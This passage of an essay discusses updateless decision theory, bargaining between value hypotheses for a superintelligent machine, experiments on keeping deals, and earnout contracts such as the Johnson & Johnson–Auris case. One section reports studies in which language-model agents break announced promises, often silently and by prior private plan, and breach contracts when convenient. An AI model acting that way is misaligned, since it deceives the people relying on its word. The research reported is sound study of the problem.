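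Demski believes that the method applies equally to uncertainty about which prior is correct. Suppose Bob treats his own theory of the cake and Alice's as two hypotheses. If he updated, he would renege, and Alice would not sign if she could predict this, so the disagreement point is half a cake, worth 20, under either theory. Being someone who complies raises Bob's expected payoff to 27 under his theory but lowers it to 3 under hers. The veto therefore rules out the cake bet. It would allow the two doctors' rule for reading tests, which is a gain under either doctor's theory.

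### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's own example, the designers of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities. Either people want the universe filled with rainbows, which would be worth 100, or they want it filled with puppies, which would be worth 90 because puppies are harder to make. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine can tell which possibility is true.

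| The machine's policy | Expected value if people care only about their own world | Expected value if people care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people want | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't want | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about their own world, an updateless machine finds out whether they want puppies or rainbows and makes what they want. If they care equally about both possible worlds, it makes rainbows in both without checking what people want, because rainbows take fewer resources to make. It does this even when it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies.

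The second column of values comes from what Demski calls "nosy neighbours", which are hypotheses on which people's values extend to worlds where those values are not the true ones. Under such a hypothesis, people who love puppies also want puppies in the world where everyone loves rainbows.

Demski points out that caring about a world that does not exist requires only facts in this world about what would have happened in that one. A detailed simulation of the rainbow-lovers' world could provide such facts, and mathematics arguably already contains a description of both worlds. Conway's Game of Life is a simple mathematical system, and anyone who cares about its patterns whether or not a computer ever runs them has values of this kind. Human values may well be nosy, so Demski does not want to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero.

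Now apply the bargaining rule to the nosy version. Let *s* be the total amount of rainbows the machine makes in the two worlds, so that *s* = 1 fills one world and *s* = 2 fills both, with puppies in all the remaining space. An updating machine makes what people want. Its policy therefore has *s* = 1 and is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The gains from any other policy are 100(*s* − 1) and 90(1 − *s*), and their product is

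−9,000(*s* − 1)².

This is zero at *s* = 1 and negative otherwise. Since the values are linear, each additional rainbow displaces a fixed number of puppies, and there are no gains from trade. The rule excludes the all-rainbow policy, but all policies with *s* = 1 tie. The machine could give people what they want, fill half of each world with rainbows and half with puppies, or give both peoples the opposite of what they want. At best, the bargain gives people what an ordinary updating machine would have given them.

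### A case in which both hypotheses gain

Trade becomes possible if the two worlds are suited to making different things. Suppose the rainbow-lovers' world is dry, so the machine can make either 100 units of rainbows or 300 of puppies there. The puppy-lovers' world is wet, so the machine can make either 300 units of rainbows or 100 of puppies there. Both hypotheses are nosy and value each unit at 1. The designers think there is an 80% chance that people love rainbows.

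| The machine's policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Expected value by the designers' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people want | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make what is cheap locally | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Always make rainbows | 400 | 0 | 320 |

An ordinary updateless machine would always make rainbows. A machine using the bargaining rule would make whatever is easiest to make locally, which gains 200 under each hypothesis, so the product of the gains is 40,000.

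*Geometric UDT* also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability. With exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, the machine would also devote about 13% of the dry world to rainbows, yielding a value of 313 if people love rainbows and 260 if they love puppies.

These exponents make the result less sensitive to how the designers divide the prior. For example, splitting the rainbow hypothesis into four identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies share its 80%. Without the exponents, the split would count the hypothesis's gain four times and shift the bargain to 313 and 260. But exponents do not remove the problem with Omega's coin, because making "tails" a separate hypothesis still gives it a veto.

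### A fair prior in place of the honest one

Any efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities, as in the geometric argument for joint policies. Here each weight applies to a hypothesis, so the weights can serve as a prior. Demski concludes that the bargained policy is still optimal for an updateless agent, but under a "fair" prior instead of the "honest" prior that expresses the agent's beliefs. In the example, making whatever is easier to produce locally is optimal under any prior that gives the rainbow hypothesis between 25% and 75%, and the designers' honest prior gives it 80%.

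Once the machine has the fair prior, evidence gives it no reason to change its policy. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that a policy's utility depends only on outward behaviour. Modification brings no gain because the original agent could already do whatever a modified one would. Demski et al. find the theorem unsatisfying because a realistic agent cannot settle every future choice in one calculation and must trust decisions it has not yet worked out.

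The theorem also does not show that anyone would want to install the fair prior. Under their honest prior, the designers expect 320 from always making rainbows and only 300 from the bargain, so they would have to accept a lower expected value to protect people who might turn out to love puppies.

After the evidence arrives, the designers may regret the bargain for another reason. If people turn out to love rainbows, the machine fills their dry world with puppies, and the 300 units of rainbows that justify this are in a wet world that does not exist. If the designers could change the policy for the dry world alone, the policy's value under the rainbow hypothesis would rise from 300 to 400. Bob is also tempted to break his bargain when the cake turns out to be red, but he made his promise to Alice, who exists and would have kept her side. Nobody in the wet world can complain if the machine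 breaks its bargain, so whether the bargain holds depends entirely on how the designers build the machine.

A fair prior may also fail to preserve the bargain without further instructions. In the original nosy example, the only prior that supports giving people what they want assigns the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. Under that prior, all the policies, including making rainbows everywhere, have the same expected value of about 95. A machine that kept the prior without the bargain could therefore ignore the puppy-lovers.

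### Losses that multiply and hypotheses that cancel

One commenter on *Geometric UDT* noticed that two negative gains multiply to a positive number. This causes a problem in Demski's own first example, in which people care only about their own world. Making what people don't want loses 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. The product is 9,000, the highest of any policy, so the formula as written selects the worst policy. As the commenter thought, this is easy to fix. The formula can be restricted to policies under which no gain is negative, as the Nash solution normally is.

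The same commenter worried that using probabilities as exponents gives unlikely hypotheses more weight when gains are smaller than 1. This is not a problem, because measuring a gain in smaller units multiplies every policy's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Demski raised a harder problem in the essay itself. Suppose the designers add two hypotheses to the dry-and-wet example, one on which people like beetles and one on which they dislike them exactly as much. Any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, and each hypothesis has a veto, so both gains must be zero. This makes the whole product of gains zero, so the rule scores a policy that triples the value under the other two hypotheses the same as no deal. When a commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair spoils everything, Demski agreed but allowed that the reasoning might contain an error.

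In the beetle example, the designers could leave the pair out of the product but keep its veto. This doesn't help if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, because then any policy that improves on the disagreement point under one hypothesis does worse than it under another. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning methods, which consider very broad sets of hypotheses. The essay suggests making the policy efficient only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes actual human values. The excluded hypotheses would lose their protection, so the designers would need to know a lot about human values before the machine starts learning them.

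### Whether rainbows everywhere is the right answer

Another critic rejects the motivating example. If people would care equally about both worlds whichever values they turned out to have, the critic argues, there is no point in finding out which values those are, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The critic suspects that this seems wrong only because real people want to follow a good process for settling what they value, rather than estimate a fixed right answer. On this view, a well-built machine would follow that process too.

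Demski accepts the critic's conclusion if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies is the best description of what people want. But Demski argues that if the mixture expresses uncertainty about their true values, maximising expected utility under it makes no sense when another policy is provably better by those values, whatever they are.

This reply is inconsistent with the example's numbers. If people love rainbows and care about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is worth 200 by their true values, while the bargained policy is worth 100. The bargain guarantees only that people do no worse than under ordinary updating. Unlike the all-rainbow policy, it gives puppy-lovers 90 instead of nothing. Demski also makes this narrower point, calling the all-rainbow result an avoidable catastrophe for them. Protecting puppy-lovers lowers the expected value from 100 to 95. Someone cautious about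 misjudging their own values may accept that loss, but maximizing expected utility does not require it.

Another commenter proposes telling the machine to fit its behaviour to the people it observes, instead of satisfying their values across all possible worlds. This would make the hypotheses less nosy by design, and the machine would then learn normally. It would also ignore any real concern people have for other worlds, and that concern was Demski's reason for keeping nosy hypotheses.

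### Learning about logic but not about physics

As of May 2026, Demski still described the aim as "allowing some changes in probabilities, without fully updating on evidence". Demski's topic page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists three essays, most recently *Geometric UDT*, so it includes no published solution to the problem of opposed hypotheses.

A reviewer posting under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the forum version of Demski's earlier essay, argues that nobody can be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning eventually means giving up on worlds that the evidence has ruled out. The reviewer would divide the two differently, with agents remaining updateless about physical facts but learning about logical ones. The reviewer expects, but has not yet proved, that this would let agents eventually learn any particular fact.

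By this standard, Bob would still owe Alice the red cake, because its colour is a physical fact. But someone who had promised to swap universes depending on a digit of pi could calculate the digit and refuse. The rule would be hard to apply to contracts that depend on both physical facts and calculations, such as a bet on next year's sales in which one party later finds a mistake in its forecasting model. Sales are a physical fact, but the forecast is calculated from the model, and the losing party could always claim that it had only just finished its calculations.

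## Experiments with software agents and with people

Researchers have built a small version of Alice and Bob's imaginary robot. They have also tested how people and language models behave in situations that resemble parts of the bargain.

### Two principals on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) turned the weight-shifting theorem into a working program in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They modified FrozenLake, a simple simulated grid where an agent moves north, south, east or west and earns a reward for reaching a goal. Their version has two goals, one for each principal the agent serves.

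Principal 1 believes that every move on the ice succeeds, and wants the agent to reach goal 1. Principal 2 believes that each move has a 20% chance of failing and taking the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose, and wants the agent to reach goal 2. The agent always knows where it is, so the outcome of each move is evidence about which principal is right.

To compute the policy, Desai and colleagues treated the imaginary coin from the theorem's proof as the agent's uncertainty about which party's world it is in. They solved the resulting decision problem by point-based value iteration, which works out the best actions for a sample of possible beliefs, in this case 331.

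In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner, then turned down toward goal 1 after eight moves. Each success had a probability of 1 under Principal 1's belief and 0.8 under Principal 2's, so it multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25. Eight successes multiply that ratio by about six, which would raise a starting weight of 25% for Principal 1 to 67%.

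On slippery ice, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had given this failure a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight dropped to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

Desai and colleagues then measured how much reward the losing principal expected as the run progressed, because parties who expect little from the agent "may be tempted to end cooperation". At each step along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations using the losing principal's model of the world and averaged the reward. Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after the first slip, while Principal 2's did not fall sharply until the agent turned. Principal 2 believed that any eight moves had an 83% chance of including a slip, and a single slip would have settled the bet in Principal 2's favour. A party can therefore be losing for some time before it wants to leave.

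However, neither principal could leave the deal, stop the agent or ask for new terms, because each is only a belief and a goal written into the program. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether the deal would last. It is also more an early demonstration of weight shifting than a test of it, since the agent followed a policy computed to shift weight. It does show that a standard planning method can find such a policy in a small world.

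Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers had taken an interest in the work but there had been no "flurry of follow up work". It is unclear whether anyone has extended the simulation since. Critch also worried that someone might simply run the formula, at the expense of those with wrong beliefs.

### Dividing lottery tickets twice

Real parties can object to a deal, and their objections depend partly on what they think is fair after seeing the evidence. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) studied how such judgements change, using 702 subjects in a San Diego laboratory. For each subject, a computer first allocated ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the subject then allocated ten more. The experimenters drew one of the 20 tickets, and the family holding it received $10.

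When the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A, most people give all ten of theirs to family B, so that the families have equal chances. They then learn that the winning ticket is one of the ten they allocated, which makes family A's tickets worthless, and they get an unexpected chance to change their allocation. Many people move half of family B's tickets to family A. Someone who always does this gives family A a 75% chance of winning, with 50% from the computer's tickets and 25% from the tickets moved.

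The 71 subjects who had previously made choices only before a draw changed 68% of the allocations they could revise, and 79% of these subjects changed at least one. Across all four main groups, the most common pattern was to equalise the chances before the draw and then divide the remaining tickets evenly after it, which happened in 44% of cases. In another 17%, subjects equalised the chances and then left their allocation alone. The most common pattern was just as frequent among subjects who had already made choices from both points of view.

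The subjects who left their allocation alone resemble a mother in an example by the economist Mark Machina. She has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. Abby wins the toss. Ben then argues that since his mother prefers a toss to picking a child, she should toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Like an updateless agent, she keeps to the plan she preferred before the toss.

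Andreoni and colleagues offered another 72 subjects a way to commit. After making an allocation, they could give up the chance to revise it. They did so 41% of the time, asked to keep the chance 30% of the time, and otherwise said they did not care. They revised 37% of their allocations, down from 65% in earlier rounds.

The subjects who chose to commit were mostly those who had little need to. Subjects who had never revised in the earlier rounds chose to commit more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same choice twice. Those who had twice switched from equal chances to an even division committed only 17% of the time, and more than half the time they asked to remain free to revise. Subjects who remained free then revised 85% of their allocations.

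The subjects who revised were not acting on impulse either. Another 46 subjects wrote instructions before the draw for what to do if one of their tickets won. Of these plans, 57% divided the tickets evenly and only 16% kept the families' original chances equal. When subjects who had revised were asked why, some wrote only "Same as before". Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to consistently apply a simple rule of treating the two families equally at whatever point one has to choose.

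A mediator who followed this rule would grant Alice and Bob their bet before anyone looked at the cake, then sincerely choose to halve the cake once it turned out to be red. Such a mediator might also refuse an offer to be bound. Alice and Bob therefore need a commitment device in place before the mediator is, because the people most likely to reopen a deal may not want one.

The experiment nevertheless studied reversals of fairness judgements, not disagreement, because everyone knew that each ticket was equally likely to win. The subjects had made no promise to the families and had nothing to gain themselves. Revising also cost nothing, whereas Alice and Bob each expect to lose 7 if they reopen their deal. Cost does seem to matter, since subjects refused to return to the original allocation in only 56% of cases when returning would have left the prize ten cents larger.

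In an earlier experiment by the economists Trautmann and van de Kuilen, players had a stake in the outcome and revised their choices with what Andreoni and colleagues call modest frequency. Those revisions are hard to interpret because the players may have changed their minds about fairness, found a convenient excuse, or changed their beliefs about what the other player would do.

### One case file, two predictions

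Disagreement is central to a series of 1990s experiments on lawsuits, reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997). Two subjects read the same 27 pages about a real case in Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One plays the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each knows that the other has the same file. Each privately predicts the award made by a judge who read the file, and is rewarded for accuracy. They then have 30 minutes to agree on a payment. If they fail, the defendant pays the judge's award, which was $30,560.

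Plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Subjects may have differed in temperament, so in one version of the experiment some learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions (Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006). Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often, apparently because knowing which side they were on had changed how they read the evidence.

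In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) ran the experiment with 49 pairs of business students. The plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

The legal fees help to explain why the size of the gap between the two sides' predictions matters. The sides exchange sealed bids every five minutes, and each failed exchange costs each side $5,000 in fees, up to $25,000. Settling at the first exchange saves the pair the full $50,000. If both sides care only about the money they expect, some payment suits them both as long as the gap is smaller than the fees they can still save. Those savings shrink by $10,000 with each failed exchange. For a pair $6,562 apart, such a payment exists through the fifth exchange, but for a pair $41,800 apart it exists only at the first.

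Babcock and colleagues also asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Merely telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments. They expected it in their opponent and thought themselves immune.

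Disagreement makes the cake bet possible, but it prevented deals between the litigants, who could settle only for a fixed payment. They were in the same position as two states that are each sure of winning a race.

The disagreement came from the litigants' roles, which the experimenters assigned at random, so a litigant who thought about it would see that he would probably have made the opposite prediction in the other role. By Hanson's argument, neither side could consistently maintain such a disagreement. When litigants spent a few minutes considering the weaknesses of their own case, most of it disappeared. If business partners disagree for similar reasons, a bet between them may rest on beliefs that neither would hold after a little reflection.

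The size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is better supported. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the version that varied when subjects learned their roles. Subjects who learned their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. They consider the replication a success, although their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to a model with no effect.

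Babcock and Loewenstein report a similar bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and the bias was associated with strikes. Autor notes that this study was not an experiment, and that the negotiators may have slanted their answers for strategic reasons or differed in ways the data did not capture.

None of this work shows whether people keep a deal, because the subjects' settlements took effect at once. It does suggest a difficulty missing from the cake example, where everyone can see that the cake is red. A party with money at stake may read ambiguous evidence in its own favour, as a buyer or seller might in a dispute over an earnout. Bob might then refuse to pay without thinking he was breaking his word.

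### Language models that make promises

In 2026, several groups tested whether agents run by large language models keep agreements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models publicly announce an action in six simple games, each played once, and then choose what to do. The models departed from their announcements in about 57% of scenarios. Some departures were selfish, but others helped everyone or benefited the other players at the model's own expense. Most of the models broke promises without writing anything that indicated it.

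A broken promise could mean that an agent changed its mind or that it never intended to comply. To separate the two, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three models write a private plan before each announcement, over ten rounds of play. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from the announcement were already in the private plan. Bob's case is different if he signs in good faith and wants to renege only after seeing the cake. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every promise in another, so Alice could learn little from a model's good conduct in one setting about how it would behave in the next. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting payoff differences appeared at once and lasted through all ten rounds.

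Two other projects studied bargains rather than announcements by having agents write contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), one agent may have to give something up early and rely on the other for a larger benefit later. The agents did poorly when their positions were unequal in this way.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) comes closest to the cake bet. Its agents use ordinary language to negotiate contracts that run over time and can specify different actions for different events, and then decide whether to carry them out. They gained less from their contracts than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. They also broke contracts when it was convenient, which suggests that such agents will need outside enforcement. They often failed to include the contingencies that the format allowed, and a bet on disagreement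 consists entirely of contingencies. The paper leaves renegotiation to future work.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments has two parties bet on a disagreement, see the evidence that settles it, and then have a chance to reopen the deal. The simulated principals bet but cannot withdraw. The people dividing tickets can change their decision but do not disagree about the odds, and the litigants disagree but cannot make their settlement depend on the award. The language models can break contracts, but nobody gave them different priors to bet on.

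The lawsuit experiment could be adapted to fill the gap. After making their predictions, a pair could agree that the defendant will pay $45,000 if the judge's award is above some figure between the two predictions, and $15,000 if it is below. The experimenters would then reveal whether the award was above or below that figure. Some pairs would be bound by their agreement, while in others the loser could withhold payment until both sides accepted new terms, with fees mounting until they did. If everyone knew the rules from the start, fewer pairs in the second group should bet.

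A comparison group would need to share the same risk but agree on the odds, for example by insuring each other against the toss of a fair coin. If losers in this group tried to reopen their deals just as often, the cause would be the wish to escape a loss, and different priors would have little to do with it.

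## What happens to real contracts built on disagreement

Buyers and sellers of companies regularly use earnouts to make the kind of bet that no experiment has yet tested, and they sometimes fight over the result. In an earnout, the buyer pays part of the price at closing, when it takes over the company, and the rest only if the company later meets a target, such as a level of sales or a regulator's approval for a drug.

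### A sale that no fixed price allows

In *Economic Determinants and Information Environment Effects of Earnouts* (Cadman, Carrizosa and Faurel, 2013), the seller accepts a deal only if the fixed payment plus the earnout it expects to receive is at least what it thinks the company is worth. The buyer accepts only if the fixed payment plus the earnout it expects to pay is at most what it thinks the company is worth. Each side uses its own beliefs, so the seller can expect to receive a larger earnout than the buyer expects to pay.

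Suppose a company has one product in development. The seller thinks the product has an 80% chance of success and the buyer thinks 40%. The company is worth $10 million more to the buyer whether or not the product succeeds, because the buyer has a better sales network.

| $ million | If the product succeeds | If it fails | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the seller keeps the company | 100 | 20 | 84 | |
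| Value to the buyer | 110 | 30 | | 62 |
| Price: 25 at closing, 80 more on success | 105 | 25 | 89 | 57 |

The seller will not take a fixed price below $84 million, and the buyer will not pay one above $62 million. With the earnout, each expects to gain $5 million and does so whether the product succeeds or fails, so an outsider can approve of the deal whatever they believe about the product's chances.

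A larger earnout adds a bet on whether the product will succeed. If the buyer pays $10 million at closing and $105 million on success, each side expects to gain $10 million, although the sale creates only $10 million in total. If the product fails, the seller ends up $10 million worse off than if it had kept the company.

Nobody could change the colour of Alice and Bob's cake, but the buyer can affect whether the product succeeds, because it runs the company until the result is known. Success adds $80 million to the company's value. An earnout of $80 million gives all of that to the seller, so the buyer has no reason to work for success. With an earnout of $105 million, the buyer is $25 million better off if the product fails. Each $1 million of earnout is worth $0.8 million to the seller, while the buyer expects it to cost $0.4 million. The earnout must therefore be at least $55 million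 to close the $22 million gap between their prices, which leaves the buyer at most $25 million of the $80 million.

Now suppose the buyer learns after closing that the product needs another $12 million and will certainly fail without it. By the buyer's estimate, the spending would add 0.4 × 80 = $32 million to the company's expected value. But under the $55 million earnout the buyer expects to keep only 0.4 × 25 = $10 million of that, so it stops. Both sides would gain by cutting the earnout to $40 million. The buyer would expect 0.4 × 40 − 12 = $4 million from continuing, and the seller would expect $32 million instead of nothing.

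Alice and Bob could not make such a change once the cake was red. Here, the earnout has created waste that a new deal can remove. A buyer who would have continued anyway can also try to get the same cut by threatening to stop, so sellers ask for a promise of effort.

### How common earnouts are and what they pay

Earnouts rose from less than 2% of deals in 1986 to 11% in 2009, according to Barbopoulos et al. (2017), and buyers typically paid about two thirds of the price up front. *Earnouts* (Cain, Denis and Denis, 2011) found that the contracts varied widely in size, length and performance measure. Its sample, from 1994 to 2003, consisted almost entirely of private companies and subsidiaries of public ones, which buyers can learn less about in advance.

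The most detailed recent figures come from *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) by SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents a company's former shareholders after a sale. The figures are compiled from the firm's own records and are not a random sample. The firm also sells services to people worried about collecting their earnouts.

| | Outside life sciences | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in 2025 with an earnout | 24% | 78% (biotechnology and pharmaceuticals only) |
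| Paid at least something | 59% of earnouts | 22% of milestones |
| Share of the maximum dollars paid | 21% | 19% |

The payment figures outside life sciences cover 100 deals that closed between 2021 and mid-2024. They include only payments made so far, so the 21% may rise. The life sciences figures cover nearly 350 deals since 2008 and leave out milestones that are not yet due.

Other compilers report different rates because they look at different deals. The law firm Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) reports earnouts in 19% of the deals it surveyed, up from 13% a year earlier. The sources agree more on the size of earnouts. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026) reports that the median earnout in SRS Acquiom's 2025 deals could add 34% to the closing payment, which makes it about a quarter of the full price. *Earnouts in M&A* (2026), by the consultancy CRA,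 analyzes purchases of private companies with earnouts and puts the earnout at 20% to 28% of total deal value in each year from 2020 to 2025. The median was 39% in deals under $10 million and 20% in deals over $500 million.

Disagreement is a common reason for earnouts. In a survey of investors that CRA cites, 92% called bridging a valuation gap an important or very important reason to use one. But a buyer short of cash can also use an earnout to delay payment, and a buyer who wants to keep the seller's managers can set an easy target that they will probably meet if they stay. Cadman and colleagues found that when the aim was to keep the managers, they did stay longer, and the buyer's estimate of what it would pay was close to the maximum. Some of the 24% are therefore hardly bets. The estimate was a smaller share of the maximum when the aim was to bridge a gap or deal with the seller's private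 information.

Since 2009, American accounting rules have required buyers to report what they expect to pay in earnouts and to revise the figure every quarter. Quinn (2013), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, followed 56 deals announced in 2009. At the time of purchase, the buyers valued the earnouts at an average of 70% of the maximum payout. Two years later the average, including anything already paid, was 53%, and a quarter of the buyers had written off essentially the whole earnout.

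So even the buyers, supposedly the pessimists, expected to pay more than they later did. A buyer who expects to pay 70% of the maximum also can't disagree very much with the seller, who can expect at most 100%. But the estimates may be too high, because a buyer reports any later reduction as profit and so has a reason to start high. When the broker OptionsXpress bought Optionetics, it valued a $35 million earnout at $14.5 million, cut that estimate to $4.8 million over two years and paid nothing.

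### From a disagreement over price to a lawsuit

Squid Soap sold its assets for $1 million in cash and up to $26.5 million more if it met certain targets. In the resulting case, *Airborne Health, Inc. v. Squid Soap, LP* (2009), the Delaware judge Travis Laster wrote that an earnout often "converts today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome". People can argue about why a business did badly as well as about what it is worth.

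Potter Anderson's *Post-Closing Earnouts in M&A Transactions* (2011) divides earnout disputes into those over whether the company met its target and those over why it missed. Buyers can influence both in many ways. CRA's examples include bringing marketing costs forward into the earnout period, recording revenue after the period ends, and charging the acquired business for head-office overheads. Each can also be an ordinary business decision, so the two sides may sincerely read the same accounts differently, as the mock litigants did with the same case file.

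Nobody knows what share of earnouts end in a dispute. Quinn found only 21 opinions about earnouts from the federal and Delaware courts for 2009 and 2010, and one lawsuit among the 56 deals. In that lawsuit, the sellers of TRS Institute alleged that the buyer had moved resources away from their customers and discouraged their relationship with the most valuable one to avoid an earnout payment of up to $3 million.

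### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robots

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion in earnouts. Auris was developing iPlatform, a six-armed robot for operating rooms, and Monarch, which steers a thin scope into the lungs. Johnson & Johnson was behind schedule on its own robot, Verb, and Auris's leaders feared it would compete with iPlatform inside the company.

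The Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) lists ten milestones. Eight required 510(k) clearance, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant to devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

| Milestone | Payment, $ million | Deadline (end of year) |
|---|---|---|
| iPlatform cleared for first abdominal operations | 400 | 2021 |
| iPlatform cleared for four wider groups of operations | 150 each | 2023 |
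| Monarch cleared for urinary tract procedures | 100 | 2020 |
| Monarch cleared for destroying diseased soft tissue | 100 | 2022 |
| Either robot cleared for a digestive tract procedure | 150 | 2023 |
| Robot sales of $575 million | 500 | 2022 |
| Robot sales of $1,650 million | 500 | 2024 |

Johnson & Johnson promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones. The contract defined these as the company's usual practice for "priority medical device products" with similar commercial potential, and both sides understood the only such product to be its orthopaedic robot, Velys. The company could consider ten factors, including expected profit, but it could not act with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment or factor the cost of earnout payments into its business decisions.

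The robots reached none of the milestones, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the former shareholders. After the purchase, Johnson & Johnson had made iPlatform compete with Verb in a contest called Project Manhattan, which Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) discusses among the breaches. Bloomberg Government's *J&J's Earnout Appeal Turns on Gaps in $3 Billion Robot Deal* (2025) reports that the trial judge, Lori Will, found that the company had "almost immediately" broken its promise to prioritise the robot. In September 2024 she awarded the sellers more than $1 billion.

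Part of the award was for fraud. During negotiations, Johnson & Johnson's chief executive told the founder of Auris on a call that one $100 million payment, for using Monarch with a Johnson & Johnson catheter to destroy lung tissue, was so certain that it was effectively money up front. Ten days before the call, Johnson & Johnson's deal team had learned that a patient had died in a study of that catheter and that the FDA had begun an inspection. Auris learned this only after the sale had closed.

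In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the judgment, including the fraud finding, but reversed the part about the first iPlatform milestone. The FDA had stopped accepting the 510(k) route for the robot's first operations and required a more demanding review called De Novo. Will had held that the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten term in every Delaware contract, required Johnson & Johnson to pursue De Novo review instead. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the contract named the 510(k) route and left the sellers with the foreseeable risk that the FDA would change course.

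About $300 million of the original award was for that milestone, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues). The final judgment was for about $811 million, which Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, calls the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

### Four causes of the same dispute

The Auris case involved four problems, any one of which can lead to a lawsuit over an earnout. The judges could tell them apart because they had the companies' internal documents.

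| Cause | What happened with Auris | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The loser of a bet wants out | The FDA closed the route on which the first milestone depended | The sellers bear the loss |
| The buyer controls the result | Johnson & Johnson gave iPlatform less than priority treatment | The buyer pays damages |
| One side has private information | Johnson & Johnson concealed the death and the inspection | The buyer pays damages for fraud |
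| The terms are vague | The sides disagreed about what "priority" efforts required | The court adopts the sellers' stricter reading |

On the first milestone, the court held the sellers to a bet they had lost. The implied covenant makes an exception only for developments that the parties could not have anticipated. It does not cover developments they merely failed to consider, though these might release an open-minded updateless agent from a bargain.

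Outside a trial, these causes are much harder to separate. When a company misses its target, the seller may have been too optimistic, the buyer may have neglected the business, or the market may have turned. All three lower the share of earnouts that buyers pay. The plaintiffs are nearly always sellers, but this also reveals little, because the buyer holds the money. A buyer who loses the bet can refuse to pay, while a seller has to sue whether it is enforcing the deal or trying to escape it.

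Quinn tried to isolate the role of private information in earnouts. A seller who knows that its company is better than it looks can accept an earnout to prove it. Quinn reasoned that buyers in such deals would discover this after closing and raise their estimates. Instead the estimates fell. The largest drop, from 71% of the maximum to 40%, came in deals where buyer and seller were from different industries and the buyer presumably knew least. Quinn concluded that earnouts mainly deal with uncertainty that both sides share.

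That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. If accepting an earnout shows that a company is good, a buyer who understands this will raise its estimate at signing and have nothing left to discover. Shared uncertainty does not explain the fall either, since sound estimates should be too low about as often as too high. Quinn also considers the recession, cautious accounting and misconduct by buyers as explanations, and acknowledges that misconduct could hide the effect of private information. Quinn's category of shared uncertainty also includes cases in which the two sides assign different probabilities, so the test cannot show how often earnouts rest on different priors.

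The clearest evidence that losers want to get out of the contract would come from earnouts with precise terms and a target that neither side can influence, such as the market price of oil. FDA approval is a less suitable target than it seems because it depends heavily on the buyer's effort, as the Auris case shows.

### What drafters change, and what it costs

Lawyers can make the measure simpler. Goulston & Storrs' *What's Market Earnout Provisions* lists revenue and EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) as the main choices. Revenue is the simpler of the two, and a buyer can't reduce it by reallocating overheads. But the sides usually disagree about the company's value, which revenue measures only loosely. Managers who will receive a share of the earnout may also chase sales that lose money.

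The payment schedule also affects how much a buyer gains by delaying sales. If the buyer owes $10 million once sales reach $50 million, it can save the whole amount by delaying one order past the deadline. If it owes 20% of sales up to $50 million, delaying a $1 million order saves only $200,000. But a sliding scale also rewards middling results, Quinn notes.

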